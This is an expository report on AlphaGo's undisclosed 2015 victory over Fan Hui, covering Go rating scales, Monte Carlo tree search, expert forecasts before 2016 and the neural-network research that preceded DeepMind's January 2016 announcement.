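# AlphaGo's undisclosed win over Fan Hui and the surprise of January 2016

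## Go, its ranks and how programs were rated

AlphaGo is a computer program built to play the board game Go by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory that Google bought in 2014. From 5 to 9 October 2015, it played five formal games in private against Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional who had won the European Go Championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015, and won them all. The public learned of this on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the program. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the first computer victory over a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap, a feat that had been thought "at least a decade away". AlphaGo's next public opponent, in March 2016, was Lee Sedol, a South Korean 9 dan professional and one of the strongest players of his generation.

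How surprising AlphaGo's win should have been depends on how strong Go programs already were and how much stronger AlphaGo was. Go has several scales for measuring playing strength, and converting between them is imprecise.

### The game, and why search alone failed

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a connected group is captured and removed when the opponent leaves it with no empty point next to it. Each player tries to control more territory than the other, and the game ends when both pass. Because Black moves first, White gets compensation points, called komi. In the Fan Hui match komi was 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw.

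A computer could in principle play Go perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. There are roughly b^d lines, where b is the average number of legal moves in a turn and d is the average number of moves in a game. Silver and colleagues give b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, which makes some 10^123 lines, and about 250 and 150 for Go, which makes some 10^360. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives the same two totals but quite different averages (37 moves a turn and 57 turns in chess, 200 and 300 in Go), so the averages indicate only rough magnitudes.

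Size alone cannot explain Go's difficulty, since chess's 10^123 is also far too large to search in full, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the resulting position with a formula called an evaluation function. They also skip lines of play that cannot change the choice of move, a technique called alpha–beta pruning. In chess, even a crude formula that counts the pieces works fairly well.

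Go has no such shortcut. All stones are alike, and a player who is behind in territory often has the better position elsewhere on the board. A stone played in the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best scoring rules anyone had found judged positions about as well as a beginner. This was arguably the worse of the two obstacles, because searching deeper helps little if the program misjudges the positions it reaches.

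### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur players hold kyu and dan ranks. A beginner starts at 30 kyu and moves down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and higher dan numbers mean stronger players. On KGS, an online Go server, the amateur scale ends at 9 dan.

The difference between two players' ranks is also the number of handicap stones the weaker player gets, which are free moves at the start that give both players an even chance. KGS's *Rating System* gives the example of a 2 dan playing a 3 kyu. They are four ranks apart, so four stones should make a good game.

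Professional ranks are a separate scale, also running from 1 to 9 dan. Professional Go organisations award these ranks, and KGS displays them but does not calculate them. Players write 2d for an amateur 2 dan and 2p for a professional one. The professional scale begins near the top of the amateur one, and some of the strongest amateurs play as well as some professionals. Professional steps are also much smaller, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each, so the gap between 1p and 9p is generally no more than two or three stones. Fan Hui and Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, were both 2 dan, but Fan Hui's rank was professional and Pachi's was on the KGS amateur scale. Pachi would have needed a handicap of many stones to play him evenly.

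KGS became the usual public measure of a program's strength because programs could play ranked humans there like any other account. The server calculates a player's rank from their ranked full-board games over the previous 180 days. For programs whose makers chose to connect them, this gave outsiders an ongoing record that no laboratory controlled.

Programs' ranks are hard to compare because they depend on hardware and thinking time. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), one poster dated the program Zen's 5 dan rank to June 2011 in fast games and January 2012 in slow ones. Results from outside KGS are even harder to compare. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, warned that human opponents' ranks came from national and server systems that "differ considerably". It also warned that the hardware ranged from two-core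 laptops at a 2014 event to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips AlphaGo used in October 2015.

### Elo ratings

Researchers who want finer distinctions than whole ranks use Elo ratings, which come from chess. An Elo rating is a number that has meaning only in comparison with another player's. If d is the first player's rating minus the second's, then for the first player

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

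Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) explains that a lead of 400 points makes the stronger player ten times as likely to win as to lose. In chess the expected score counts a draw as half a win, but Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws, so the expected score is the chance of winning.

Silver and colleagues use a gap of 230 points as their reference. Dividing 230 by 400 gives 0.575; ten to the power of −0.575 is about 0.266; and 1 / 1.266 is 0.79. The stronger player wins 79% of games, which they equate with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. (Their methods section prints the formula with the exponential function, base e, where it should have a power of ten. Anyone who follows it literally gets 64%.)

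KGS uses the same curve, with ranks in place of ratings. According to KGS's *Rating System Math*, the chance that A beats B in an even game is 1 / (1 + e^(k(RankB − RankA))), and each handicap stone lowers White's rank by one in the calculation. A 79% chance of beating a player one rank lower corresponds to a k of about 1.32. The server varies k with the players' strength, and its documentation says that the effect of more than a few handicap stones is probably not linear.

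So one should treat "230 points is one dan" with some care, and DeepMind's own tournament of Go programs shows why. It gave these ratings to four programs that existed before AlphaGo, each playing at about five seconds a move:

| Program | Best rank on KGS | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| GnuGo | 5 kyu | 431 |

Crazy Stone and Pachi are four ranks apart on KGS and 631 points apart in the tournament, or about 158 points a rank. Between Pachi and GnuGo, it is about 145. The mismatch may be partly because DeepMind ran different versions of the programs from the ones that earned the KGS ranks. Still, the choice of conversion matters for large gaps, since 1,000 Elo points are a little over four ranks at 230 points a rank and more than six at 158.

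The link between these programs and human professionals is less direct than the table suggests. Silver and colleagues fixed the scale using Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 from a website that ranks professionals. He played none of the four programs in this tournament and is linked to them only through AlphaGo, which played both him and them.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The programs at the top of that table were strong because they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006. A half-finished Go position is very hard to judge, so in place of the missing evaluation function the program plays the game to the end many thousands of times, with partly random moves, and counts who wins. This works because a finished game is easy to score. As it plays, the program builds a tree of the positions it has looked at and records how often it has tried each move and how often that move led to a win.

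Gelly and colleagues divide each round of the search into four phases:

1. *Descent.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, at each point taking the move with the highest score so far.
2. *Roll-out.* When it runs off the edge of the tree, it plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. *Update.* It adds the result to the record of every move it passed through on the way down.
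4. *Growth.* It adds the first new position from the roll-out to the tree.

When time runs out, a program can simply play the move it has tried most often.

If the program always chose the move with the best record in the first phase, one unlucky early roll-out could make it abandon a good move permanently. Many programs therefore add a bonus for moves they have seldom tried. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) gives one standard rule, taken from the mathematics of gambling machines. It scores a move as its average result plus √(2 ln n / m), where n is the number of tries for all moves together and m is the number for this move. Suppose a program has run 100 simulations, trying move A 80 times and winning 60% of them, and trying move B 20 times and winning 50%. A scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next simulation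 goes to B, although A has the better record. B's bonus shrinks as it is tried more often, and if it keeps losing, the search gradually returns to A. The tree therefore grows deeper where the play is promising.

Averaging the results of thousands of random games separates positions that are easy to win from positions that are hard to win, and the tree search corrects much of the remaining error. Programmers got better results when the roll-outs favoured common patterns from expert games instead of being purely random. This helped only up to a point, because roll-outs that are too predictable repeat the same mistake in every simulation, and averaging doesn't remove it.

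The effect on playing strength was large. Before 2006, the best classical programs, such as The Many Faces of Go, were ranked 6 kyu on KGS. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Its 4 dan rank already put it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players on the server, according to Gelly and colleagues.

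Games against professionals, always played with a handicap, showed the same trend. In 2008 MoGo beat Kim Myungwan (8p) with nine stones, the maximum handicap, and in 2009 it beat Zhou Junxun (9p) with seven. Zen beat Aoba Kaori (4p) with six in 2010 and Takemiya Masaki (9p) with four in 2012. Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida (9p) with four in 2013. These are mostly single games, and the list leaves out losses, so they show the trend better than the exact level. Programs of the early 2010s were therefore strong amateurs, several stones weaker than the best professionals. In late 2011, Browne and colleagues judged the method competitive with top humans on small boards but "far short of their level" on the standard board.

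### Jumps in strength and jumps in public knowledge

All of these measurements are limited to programs the public has seen. When a much stronger program appears in the news, the best program in existence may have become much stronger in a short time, or it may have improved at an ordinary pace in private before the news came out all at once. If a laboratory's program gains one rank every four months but the laboratory publishes only once a year, outsiders see nothing for a year and then a leap of three ranks, while the engineers see steady gains.

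The *disclosure lag* is the time between a laboratory obtaining a result and the public learning of it. For the match against Fan Hui it was 110 days, counting from the last game. To measure how long the public was wrong about the state of the art, the count should instead start when the program became good enough to win, which was presumably some time before the match. That date is usually much harder to find than the date of a match.

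In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay on whether general-purpose AI is likely to arrive abruptly, the research group AI Impacts defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years it would have taken to reach that level at the earlier rate. Their example is a jump in the ratings of chess programs in 2007, worth a bit over five years. In this report, the word means a jump in playing strength worth several years.

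The definition needs a past rate of progress, and choosing one takes judgment. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts generally assumes a linear or exponential trend and averages over earlier data. For Go, the choice of rate makes a great difference. Zen gained four ranks on KGS between 2009 and 2012, so at that pace a sudden gain of four more ranks would equal three years of progress. Crazy Stone was 5 dan in January 2012 and reached 6 dan only in March 2014. At that pace, the same four ranks would equal more than eight years of progress.

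## What was forecast for computer Go before 2016

The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early goes back to DeepMind's own paper. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed an even-game win over a professional to be at least ten years away. They cited a 2000 survey of game-playing programs by Jonathan Schaeffer, a 2002 survey of computer Go by Martin Müller, and a 2014 magazine article by Alan Levinovitz. Two of the three were more than a decade old when AlphaGo played Fan Hui in 2015, so a prediction made in 2002 that such a win was at least a decade away would have been correct.

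### Where the decade came from

In 2001 Schaeffer, whose team at the University of Alberta had built a world-champion checkers program, wrote that Go programs of world-championship calibre would take many decades of research, citing Müller. In the abstract of his survey, *Computer Go* (2002), Müller called Go one of the biggest challenges facing game programmers but gave no date.

They had good reason, because the programs of the time were weak. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, very strong players in 1998 could still give a program 25 to 30 stones and win. In a game that year, included in the slides of his talk *Computer Go Research* (2015), Müller gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won by six points. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered about a million US dollars for a program that could beat teenage trainee professionals in even games, with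 smaller prizes for wins with a handicap. When its sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, no program had won with fewer than eleven stones.

Other writers of those years also thought computers were far from mastering Go. The blog post *Notch one more for computers* quotes a New York Times article, published two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, which said that computers might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go. A 2002 editorial in the ICGA Journal, which covers computer games research, identified the obstacle as strong players' use of visual perception and experience to judge a position. It said a program was unlikely to imitate this in the foreseeable future.

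Levinovitz's article is the only reference recent enough to describe what people thought shortly before AlphaGo. It appeared in Wired on 12 May 2014, as the American Go E-Journal noted in *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). Levinovitz went to Tokyo for the UEC Cup, an annual tournament whose top two programs each play a professional. Crazy Stone, with four handicap stones, beat Norimoto Yoda, a leading Japanese professional, who then beat Zen.

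After the match, Levinovitz asked Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. Levinovitz thought even ten years could be too optimistic, since programs had made little progress over the previous year and might have reached a barrier between amateur and professional play. He had some evidence for this from the cognitive scientist Michael Harré, who had found that players' moves become more predictable as they get stronger, until they approach professional level, and then become less predictable. Nearly all programmers believed that computers would eventually succeed, but many Go players were not convinced.

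The recent support for "at least a decade" is therefore one programmer's reluctant guess and a journalist's suspicion that the guess was too short. Coulom was well placed to guess, since he had invented Monte Carlo tree search and written one of the two strongest Go programs in the world, but he was only answering one question after a game.

By then Schaeffer had also changed his mind. In July 2014 he, Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto described the state of the field in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. They admitted that progress had slowed in the past few years, but expected that Monte Carlo search with a little more Go knowledge would eventually match the best humans. According to the article's biographical note, Schaeffer now found it plausible that a computer would soon beat Go's grandmasters. He said that ten years earlier he had thought it would not happen in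 his lifetime. The Nature paper, submitted in November 2015, cites Schaeffer's view from 2000 rather than the one he had published 16 months before.

### Shorter forecasts

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made a shorter forecast than Coulom's ten years. In 2011 he extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years, or by 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about a year later than Yamashita had predicted.

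Players who followed the programs on KGS were also impressed by how quickly they were improving, but predicted a longer timeline. In the 2011 forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one poster noted that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years before and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off. Another wondered why, if programs were so strong, a computer had failed to beat a low-dan amateur the previous winter.

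Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had already predicted in 2007 that a program would beat the best Go players in about ten years. He wanted to use the approach his team had used for chess, which combined specialised hardware with a very fast alpha–beta search, and was organising a student project at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing to test the idea. He doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role in such a program. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2017, as his forecast implied, but it did so using Monte Carlo methods.

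In early 2015 Michael Bowling, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta whose group had just essentially solved a form of two-player poker, predicted superhuman Go within five years. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for video games, recalled that game-AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Both remarks reached a wider public only after DeepMind's announcement, when people who had expected a quick win had good reason to mention it, so they deserve a little less weight than forecasts published beforehand.

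Müller's 2015 talk is probably the best record of expert opinion just before the Fan Hui match. He gave it about a month earlier, at a conference on AI and games, and said that programs were getting closer to the best humans but that the gap was "still large". He quoted the games researcher Simon Lucas, who said a program would win a match against top players in less than ten years, and asked the audience for their own predictions. Müller added that this might never happen, and gave shogi and Chinese chess as examples. Programs were already very strong in both games, so he presumably meant that perhaps nobody would arrange a match.

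| Year | Forecaster | Event | Time given | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | New York Times | Computer beats humans | 100 years or more | 2097 or later |
| 2001 | Schaeffer | World-championship strength | Many decades | After 2021 |
| 2007 | Hsu | Computer beats the best players | About 10 years | 2017 |
| 2011 | Forum poster | Better than human | Maybe 10 years | 2021 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Better than the best humans | About 4 years | 2015 |
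| 2014 | Coulom | Win without a handicap | Maybe 10 years | 2024 |
| 2014 | Schaeffer | Computer beats grandmasters | Plausibly soon | None |
| 2015 | Bowling | Superhuman play | At most 5 years | By 2020 |
| 2015 | Lucas | Match win against top players | Under 10 years | Before 2025 |

Except for the two oldest entries, every dated forecast falls between 2015 and 2025, and Coulom's is near the end of that range.

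### The data forecasters had

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gathered much of the record of Go programs' past performance. Katja Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, to study whether algorithms improve smoothly or in jumps. Go was one of the cases, and Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades.

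The evidence for the early part of that trend is weak. It relies partly on estimates by David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go. He warned that programs before KGS seldom entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. The Ing prize games are another source for the 1990s, but they overstate the programs' strength. Handtalk beat the trainees with an eleven-stone handicap in 1997, but according to Müller's slides, it lost to a 5 kyu amateur a year later with a handicap of 17 stones. KGS ranks are much better evidence because they come from many games against many people. Zen improved by close to one dan a year on KGS from 2009 to 2013.

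Grace also tried to separate better programming from faster computers. In tests of MoGo and a weaker program, each doubling of computation added about 100 Elo points, with later doublings adding less. A program therefore won roughly 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power. Grace estimated from this that hardware could account for about half of all progress in Go. DeepMind's tournament suggests that a rank is worth 158 to 230 Elo points. At that rate, gaining one rank on KGS would take three to five times as much computation, and more for the strongest programs. But the programmers Levinovitz met told him that a program's strength depended almost entirely on its code, and Crazy Stone and Zen ran on 64-core machines that anyone could buy.

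Handicap games against professionals measured the remaining gap most directly, and the gap had stopped shrinking. Programs beat Takemiya in 2012, Ishida in 2013 and Yoda in 2014, each time with a four-stone handicap. In a 2015 talk, Müller said that programs occasionally beat professionals with four stones but lost with three. The day before the talk, Zen had lost to two professionals despite a four-stone handicap. One of them was Zhou Junxun, who had lost to MoGo in 2009 when the program had seven stones.

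These games also have a selection problem. The list on computer-go.info covers well-publicised matches and matches that followed a tournament, and organisers tend to choose a handicap that makes for a close game. A winning program may have needed fewer stones than it got.

Extending such records into the future takes only arithmetic, but the answer depends heavily on which years go in. Suppose that the weakest professionals play at about 9 dan on KGS and that the best are two or three stones stronger. Then the records give roughly these dates:

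| Record | Pace | Level with the weakest professionals | Level with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen on KGS, 2009–2012 | 4 ranks in 3 years | 2015 | 2016–2017 |
| Crazy Stone on KGS, 2012–2014 | 1 rank in 26 months | 2020 | 2025–2027 |
| Handicaps against top professionals, 2008–2012 | 5 stones in 4 years | 2013 | 2015 |
| The same, 2008–2015 | 5 stones in 7 years | 2017 | 2021 |

Crazy Stone, for example, reached 6 dan in March 2014. At one rank every 26 months, it would reach 9 dan in September 2020 and be two or three ranks above that some time between 2025 and 2027. The handicap rows start from MoGo's nine-stone win in 2008. Müller's slides list that game as eight stones, which would make the dates in the last column about a year later.

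Yamashita made his calculation in 2011, when programs were improving quickly. If he had repeated it in 2014, he would surely have got a later date. Coulom's forecast of ten years is very close to what his own program's recent rate of improvement implied, though it looks like pure intuition.

### Which win, and by whom?

The forecasters were also predicting different events. Silver and colleagues wrote about beating a professional, which AlphaGo did when it beat Fan Hui, a 2 dan. Coulom was speaking just after a game against Yoda, in an article about whether machines could beat top players, so he most likely had a top player in mind. Yamashita, Bowling and Lucas all meant the best humans. On the figures above, beating a professional and beating the best humans are one to seven years apart, depending on the pace. Coulom's answer therefore fits the match against Lee Sedol much better than the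 one against Fan Hui, and it is poor evidence for the claim it is cited for in the Nature paper.

The forecasts were even more ambiguous about who would do the work. Grace noted that individuals, pairs or university groups had written nearly all the Go programs of the day. Zen had one main programmer, and Coulom had stopped working on Crazy Stone for almost two years after 2008 because he felt that nobody valued it. Müller had argued in *Computer Go: a Research Agenda* (1998) that the community's organisation held computer Go back at least as much as the technical problems did. He still complained in his 2015 slides that there was no coordinated effort to build a top program and that many authors did not publish or talk enough.

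Coulom's estimate is naturally read as assuming that a few people would keep improving their programs in their spare time or on small grants. By contrast, the paper that announced AlphaGo had twenty authors. Champandard's colleagues were asking what would happen if a rich company joined in, so both could be right. Nobody seems to have forecast how likely a company was to do so, though by 2014 that was arguably the most important probability to estimate.

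To build Deep Blue, IBM had kept a full-time team on chess for years and built special chips. Hsu's plan for Go assumed a similar full-scale project once his students had tested the idea. A forecaster who took that history seriously would have put some weight on a large company doing the same for Go and progressing faster than Zen and Crazy Stone had.

### Did trend lines beat intuition?

Yamashita's extrapolation came closer than Coulom's guess. This is to be expected, because people who build a program know its failures in detail, and if they can't solve most of them, they will naturally think success is far off. Two days of the 2014 tournament showed some of these failures. Crazy Stone lost the final to Zen because it mistook a doomed group of stones for a safe one. According to Müller, most programs could work out one life-or-death fight but not two at the same time. Professionals had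 beaten Zen 6–0 in 2012 even on the small 9-by-9 board, where Schaeffer and his co-authors rated the best programs as equal to the best humans.

Extrapolating from a trend line means assuming that solutions will keep appearing at about the same rate as before, without considering the particular unsolved problems. Some of those solutions will be ideas that nobody has had yet. Monte Carlo tree search was once such an idea. Progress had stalled by 2004, and programmers seemed to have run out of options, but Coulom's method changed the field two years later. Levinovitz thought that programs might need another breakthrough as large before they could challenge professionals. He was right, but DeepMind was already working on one when his article appeared, or soon would be, and research groups published early results with neural networks within months.

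Yet Yamashita's success is weaker evidence for trend lines than it looks. His line described public programs, and the forecast failed for those: in September 2015 they were still losing to professionals even with a handicap of three or four stones. It came out nearly right because a company whose work was not in his data built a much stronger program at about the time the old trend would have reached the same level, had it continued. His success was partly luck, as Hsu's was.

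In the Ing prize games, the handicap programs received against trainees fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997, or one stone a year. Extrapolating that rate would have predicted even games in 2008 against the trainees, who were about 6 dan on the European scale. Zen reached 1 dan on KGS in 2009, and Crazy Stone reached 6 dan in 2014. The two scales do not match exactly, but the extrapolated date was about six years too early, the opposite of Coulom's error.

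The table has so few forecasts that one more in either direction would change the overall pattern. These are also the forecasts that people remembered. After January 2016, DeepMind and the press had a reason to quote forecasts of a long wait, which made the result more impressive, while people who had been confident all along had a reason to quote forecasts of a short one. Predictions that nobody found useful have mostly disappeared. No forecaster in the table gave a probability, so "maybe ten years" could mean anything from near certainty that it would take that long to a casual guess.

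Nobody appears to have systematically surveyed experts about computer Go before 2016. A survey might have settled what they believed, but it would have needed to ask a few dozen programmers and strong players when a program would have an even chance of beating a professional, when it would have an even chance of beating the champion, and whether their answers would change if a large company took up the problem. Without such a survey, the claim that "experts expected another decade" can be attributed only to Coulom and an unknown number of people who agreed with him.

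A simpler version of the forecasts still appears in *Learning to Play*, a textbook dated October 2026 with a preface signed in 2020. Plaat (2026) writes that specialists had thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away, and beating the very best humans even further off, but does not name any of them in the passage. This also differs from Coulom's estimate. He gave ten years for a win without a handicap, in a setting where the opponents were top professionals, while the textbook gives ten years as the minimum for the easier feat of reaching grandmaster level.

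## What published research showed in 2014 and 2015

The Go programs of early 2014 got their knowledge of good moves from hand-written rules and fairly simple statistics. In December 2014, two research groups showed that a neural network could learn much more from records of human games. One group worked at Google and DeepMind, so outsiders could have known that DeepMind was working on Go, and roughly how, ten months before its program played Fan Hui.

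### Two networks that predicted expert moves

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Training sets these numbers through repeated small corrections. Both groups used a convolutional network, which had recently transformed image recognition. It passes small filters over every part of a grid, in this case the Go board, and later layers combine the local patterns into larger ones. The input records where the stones are and how close each group is to capture, and the output is a probability for each possible next move. The network trains on millions of positions from human games, and each correction makes the move the human played more probable. Its accuracy is the share of new positions in which its first choice matches the human's move. DeepMind later called such a network a policy network.

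In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained an eight-layer network on a single consumer graphics card. They trained it for about four days on each of two collections: 81,000 professional games and 86,000 games between strong players on KGS. It correctly predicted 41.1% of moves in the professional games and 44.4% in the KGS games, compared with 36.9% and 40.9% for the best earlier results they knew of.

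The gain of four percentage points made a large difference in play. Earlier move predictors had played poorly on their own, and GnuGo had consistently beaten some of them. Clark and Storkey's networks beat GnuGo in 85% to 91% of games by playing the most probable move, without looking ahead. They also won 12% to 14% of games against Fuego, which used Monte Carlo tree search and had ten seconds a move. Clark and Storkey estimated their networks' strength at about 4 or 5 kyu.

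The Google and DeepMind group published a stronger network the same month. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a twelve-layer network with 2.3 million parameters, developed with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games and 50 graphics chips working in parallel. The network correctly predicted the move played in 55.2% of positions. Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur, scored 52% on a sample of the same positions, with a margin of error of about six points.

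Part of the eleven-point lead over the Edinburgh network came from telling DeepMind's network how recently each stone had been played, which helps because players often answer close to the last move. Clark and Storkey left this information out because they wanted their network's predictions to depend on the position itself. They noted that an earlier network's accuracy had fallen from 34.6% to 21.8% without it. DeepMind's network did play better, though. It beat GnuGo in 97% of games and won 47% against Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 roll-outs a move, and 11% when Pachi ran 100,000.

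Larger networks clearly did better. With three layers instead of twelve, DeepMind's network predicted 48% of moves and beat GnuGo in only 62% of games. Both groups reported that they had not reached the limit of what larger networks could do, so any laboratory with more hardware could expect further gains.

Both also described combining such a network with tree search as the obvious next step. The human's move was among the DeepMind network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time, so a search could usually consider only those ten. Looking four moves ahead would then mean 10,000 lines of play, instead of about 3.9 billion with 250 choices a turn. Monte Carlo search was also good at judging whether large groups of stones would survive, which the network sometimes got wrong.

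Maddison and colleagues had already tried combining the network with search. The network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate 128 positions, so the search continued without waiting for it and used its evaluations when they were ready. With 100,000 roll-outs a move, the combined program beat the bare network in 87% of games, a lead of about 325 Elo points. The bare network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a deficit of about 365 points. If results against one opponent carry over to another, which they do only approximately, the combined program was roughly level with Pachi at 100,000 roll-outs. Pachi was four ranks below Zen and Crazy Stone on KGS. Anyone who made this calculation in December 2014 would have concluded that DeepMind's method was promising but its program was still mediocre.

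### Hassabis's target of 2016

DeepMind's next paper on Go was the one in *Nature*, but its co-founder and head, Demis Hassabis, spoke publicly about the project well before then. On 19 February 2015 he gave a talk in Cambridge, and Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go there when Hassabis was an undergraduate, was in the audience. The next day Matthews (2015) wrote in *Go and AI*, a thread on a Go forum, that Hassabis expected Go to be a solved problem for artificial intelligence by about 2016. DeepMind apparently already had a program at about Matthews's own level, 3 dan on the British scale, and it hadn't got there by refining the usual techniques.

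Matthews explained later in the thread that by "solved" he meant what Deep Blue had done in chess. Some posters argued about the term, since mathematicians call a game solved only when the result of perfect play is known. Others doubted the forecast. One offered to bet a few thousand that it was wrong, and another wrote that whoever made such statements did not know what he was talking about. But one poster linked to DeepMind's December paper, and another described AlphaGo's method almost exactly, with the network choosing candidate moves for the tree search. He had heard that this might reach professional level and called it a leap of faith.

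The report is second-hand, but Matthews wrote it down within a day and long before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot have improved it. It gave the public a starting strength, a method and a target date. The forecast was much shorter than Coulom's ten years and came from someone who could see the program. The people who read it mostly discounted it, which was understandable because heads of technology companies often promise too much.

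### The best known programs against humans

Meanwhile the public programs were making little progress against professionals. The following games from computer-go.info took place on the full board between March and November 2015, in date order:

| Program | Opponent | Handicap stones | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun (9p) | 3 | Lost |
| DolBaram | Cho Chikun (9p) | 4 | Won |
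| Zen | Miori Shimosaka (2p) | 3 | Lost |
| Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou (6p) | 4 | Lost twice |
| Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou (6p) | 5 | Won |
| Zen | Franz-Josef Dickhut (6d) | None | Won 1, lost 3 |
| DolBaram | Lian Xiao (7p) | 4 and 5 | Lost both |
| DolBaram | Lian Xiao (7p) | 6 | Won |

DolBaram, a Korean program, was one of the two or three strongest publicly known Go programs. It played Lian on 14 November, five weeks after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui five times without a handicap. DolBaram's handicap went up by one stone after each loss and down by one after each win. It lost with four stones, lost again with five and won with six, two more than Müller said programs had needed to win occasionally against a professional.

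Zen's match with Dickhut, a German amateur, gives a better estimate of how far the program was from Fan Hui's level, because Dickhut and Fan Hui both had European ratings. Dickhut was rated 2,547 and Fan Hui 2,759. The ratings of other amateurs on the same list suggest that a rank is worth about 115 points, so Fan Hui was nearly two ranks stronger than Dickhut. Zen won one game in four against Dickhut, which puts it about one rank below him. On this estimate, Zen, one of the best public programs, was roughly three ranks weaker than Fan Hui in the autumn of 2015. Four games are a small sample, but the estimate fits Zen's loss to Shimosaka, another 2 dan professional, with a three-stone handicap.

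### Facebook's Darkforest

Facebook entered the field in 2015. Yuandong Tian of its AI research group put a program called Darkforest on KGS on 31 August, five weeks before AlphaGo's match. By early November, when the project was only two or three months old, it had reached the general press. The American Go E-Journal's *Facebook Tackles Go With “Deep Learning” AI* (2015) relayed a Wired story about it.

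The technical account, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), followed later in November. It described a twelve-layer network trained to predict the next three moves instead of one, so that it would learn plans as well as immediate replies. The network predicted the next move with 57.1% accuracy, only two points better than DeepMind's network of the year before, but the gap in play was much wider. Without search, Tian and Zhu's best network won 73% of games against Pachi at 100,000 roll-outs, where DeepMind's had won 11%. Some of this improvement came from adjusting the training rate and from using professional games. Training took about two weeks on four graphics chips, so by late 2015 a two-person team could far outdo what DeepMind had published.

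Darkforest joined its network to the search more tightly than DeepMind's first attempt had. When the search reached a new position, it waited for the network to rank the moves, then considered only the best few, usually three or five, and chose among them by the standard rule of Monte Carlo tree search. It still relied entirely on roll-outs to evaluate positions. With only 1,000 roll-outs, the combined program beat one of the networks playing without search in 85% of games. The drawback was that the search never considered a move ranked below the top few, even if it was the one move that saved a group.

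In *Go at Facebook*, Anders Kierulf (2015), who writes the Go program SmartGo, called the 1 dan rank of Facebook's network impressive but thought the results with tree search were mixed. He noted that the search could run about 3,000 roll-outs in the time the network took to evaluate one board, and doubted that the network was the best use of computing power. Tian and Zhu's revised paper gives less discouraging figures of about 3,200 roll-outs in the time the network took to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, or 25 per position. Kierulf thought that Zen and Crazy Stone had nothing to fear while Facebook and Google looked for general solutions, but that things would get interesting once the companies set out to beat the strongest humans, which DeepMind had already been trying to do for months.

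Darkforest then improved by two to three dan in a few months. The networks alone held ranks from about 1 to 3 dan on KGS, and by January 2016 the version with tree search was at 5 dan. Tian and Zhu's paper gave the 5 dan rank only in a later revision, but anyone could see it on the server. Some of the gain came from hardware, since the version with search used 44 graphics chips and took 13 seconds a move. Darkforest was still behind Zen and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan earlier. With a four-stone handicap, it won one game and lost one against a Korean 6 dan professional.

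### The hint of November 2015

Soon after Facebook's paper appeared, reporters wrote about an interview Hassabis had given to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Asked whether there might be a surprise about Go, he smiled and said that he couldn't talk about it yet, but that in a few months there would be "quite a big surprise". The technology site Re/code headlined its story *Google DeepMind Founder Says AI Machines Have Beat Board Game Go* (2015), which claimed much more than he had said but was close to the truth. The American Go E-Journal reported the hint on 24 November in *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He’s Cracked Go* (2015).

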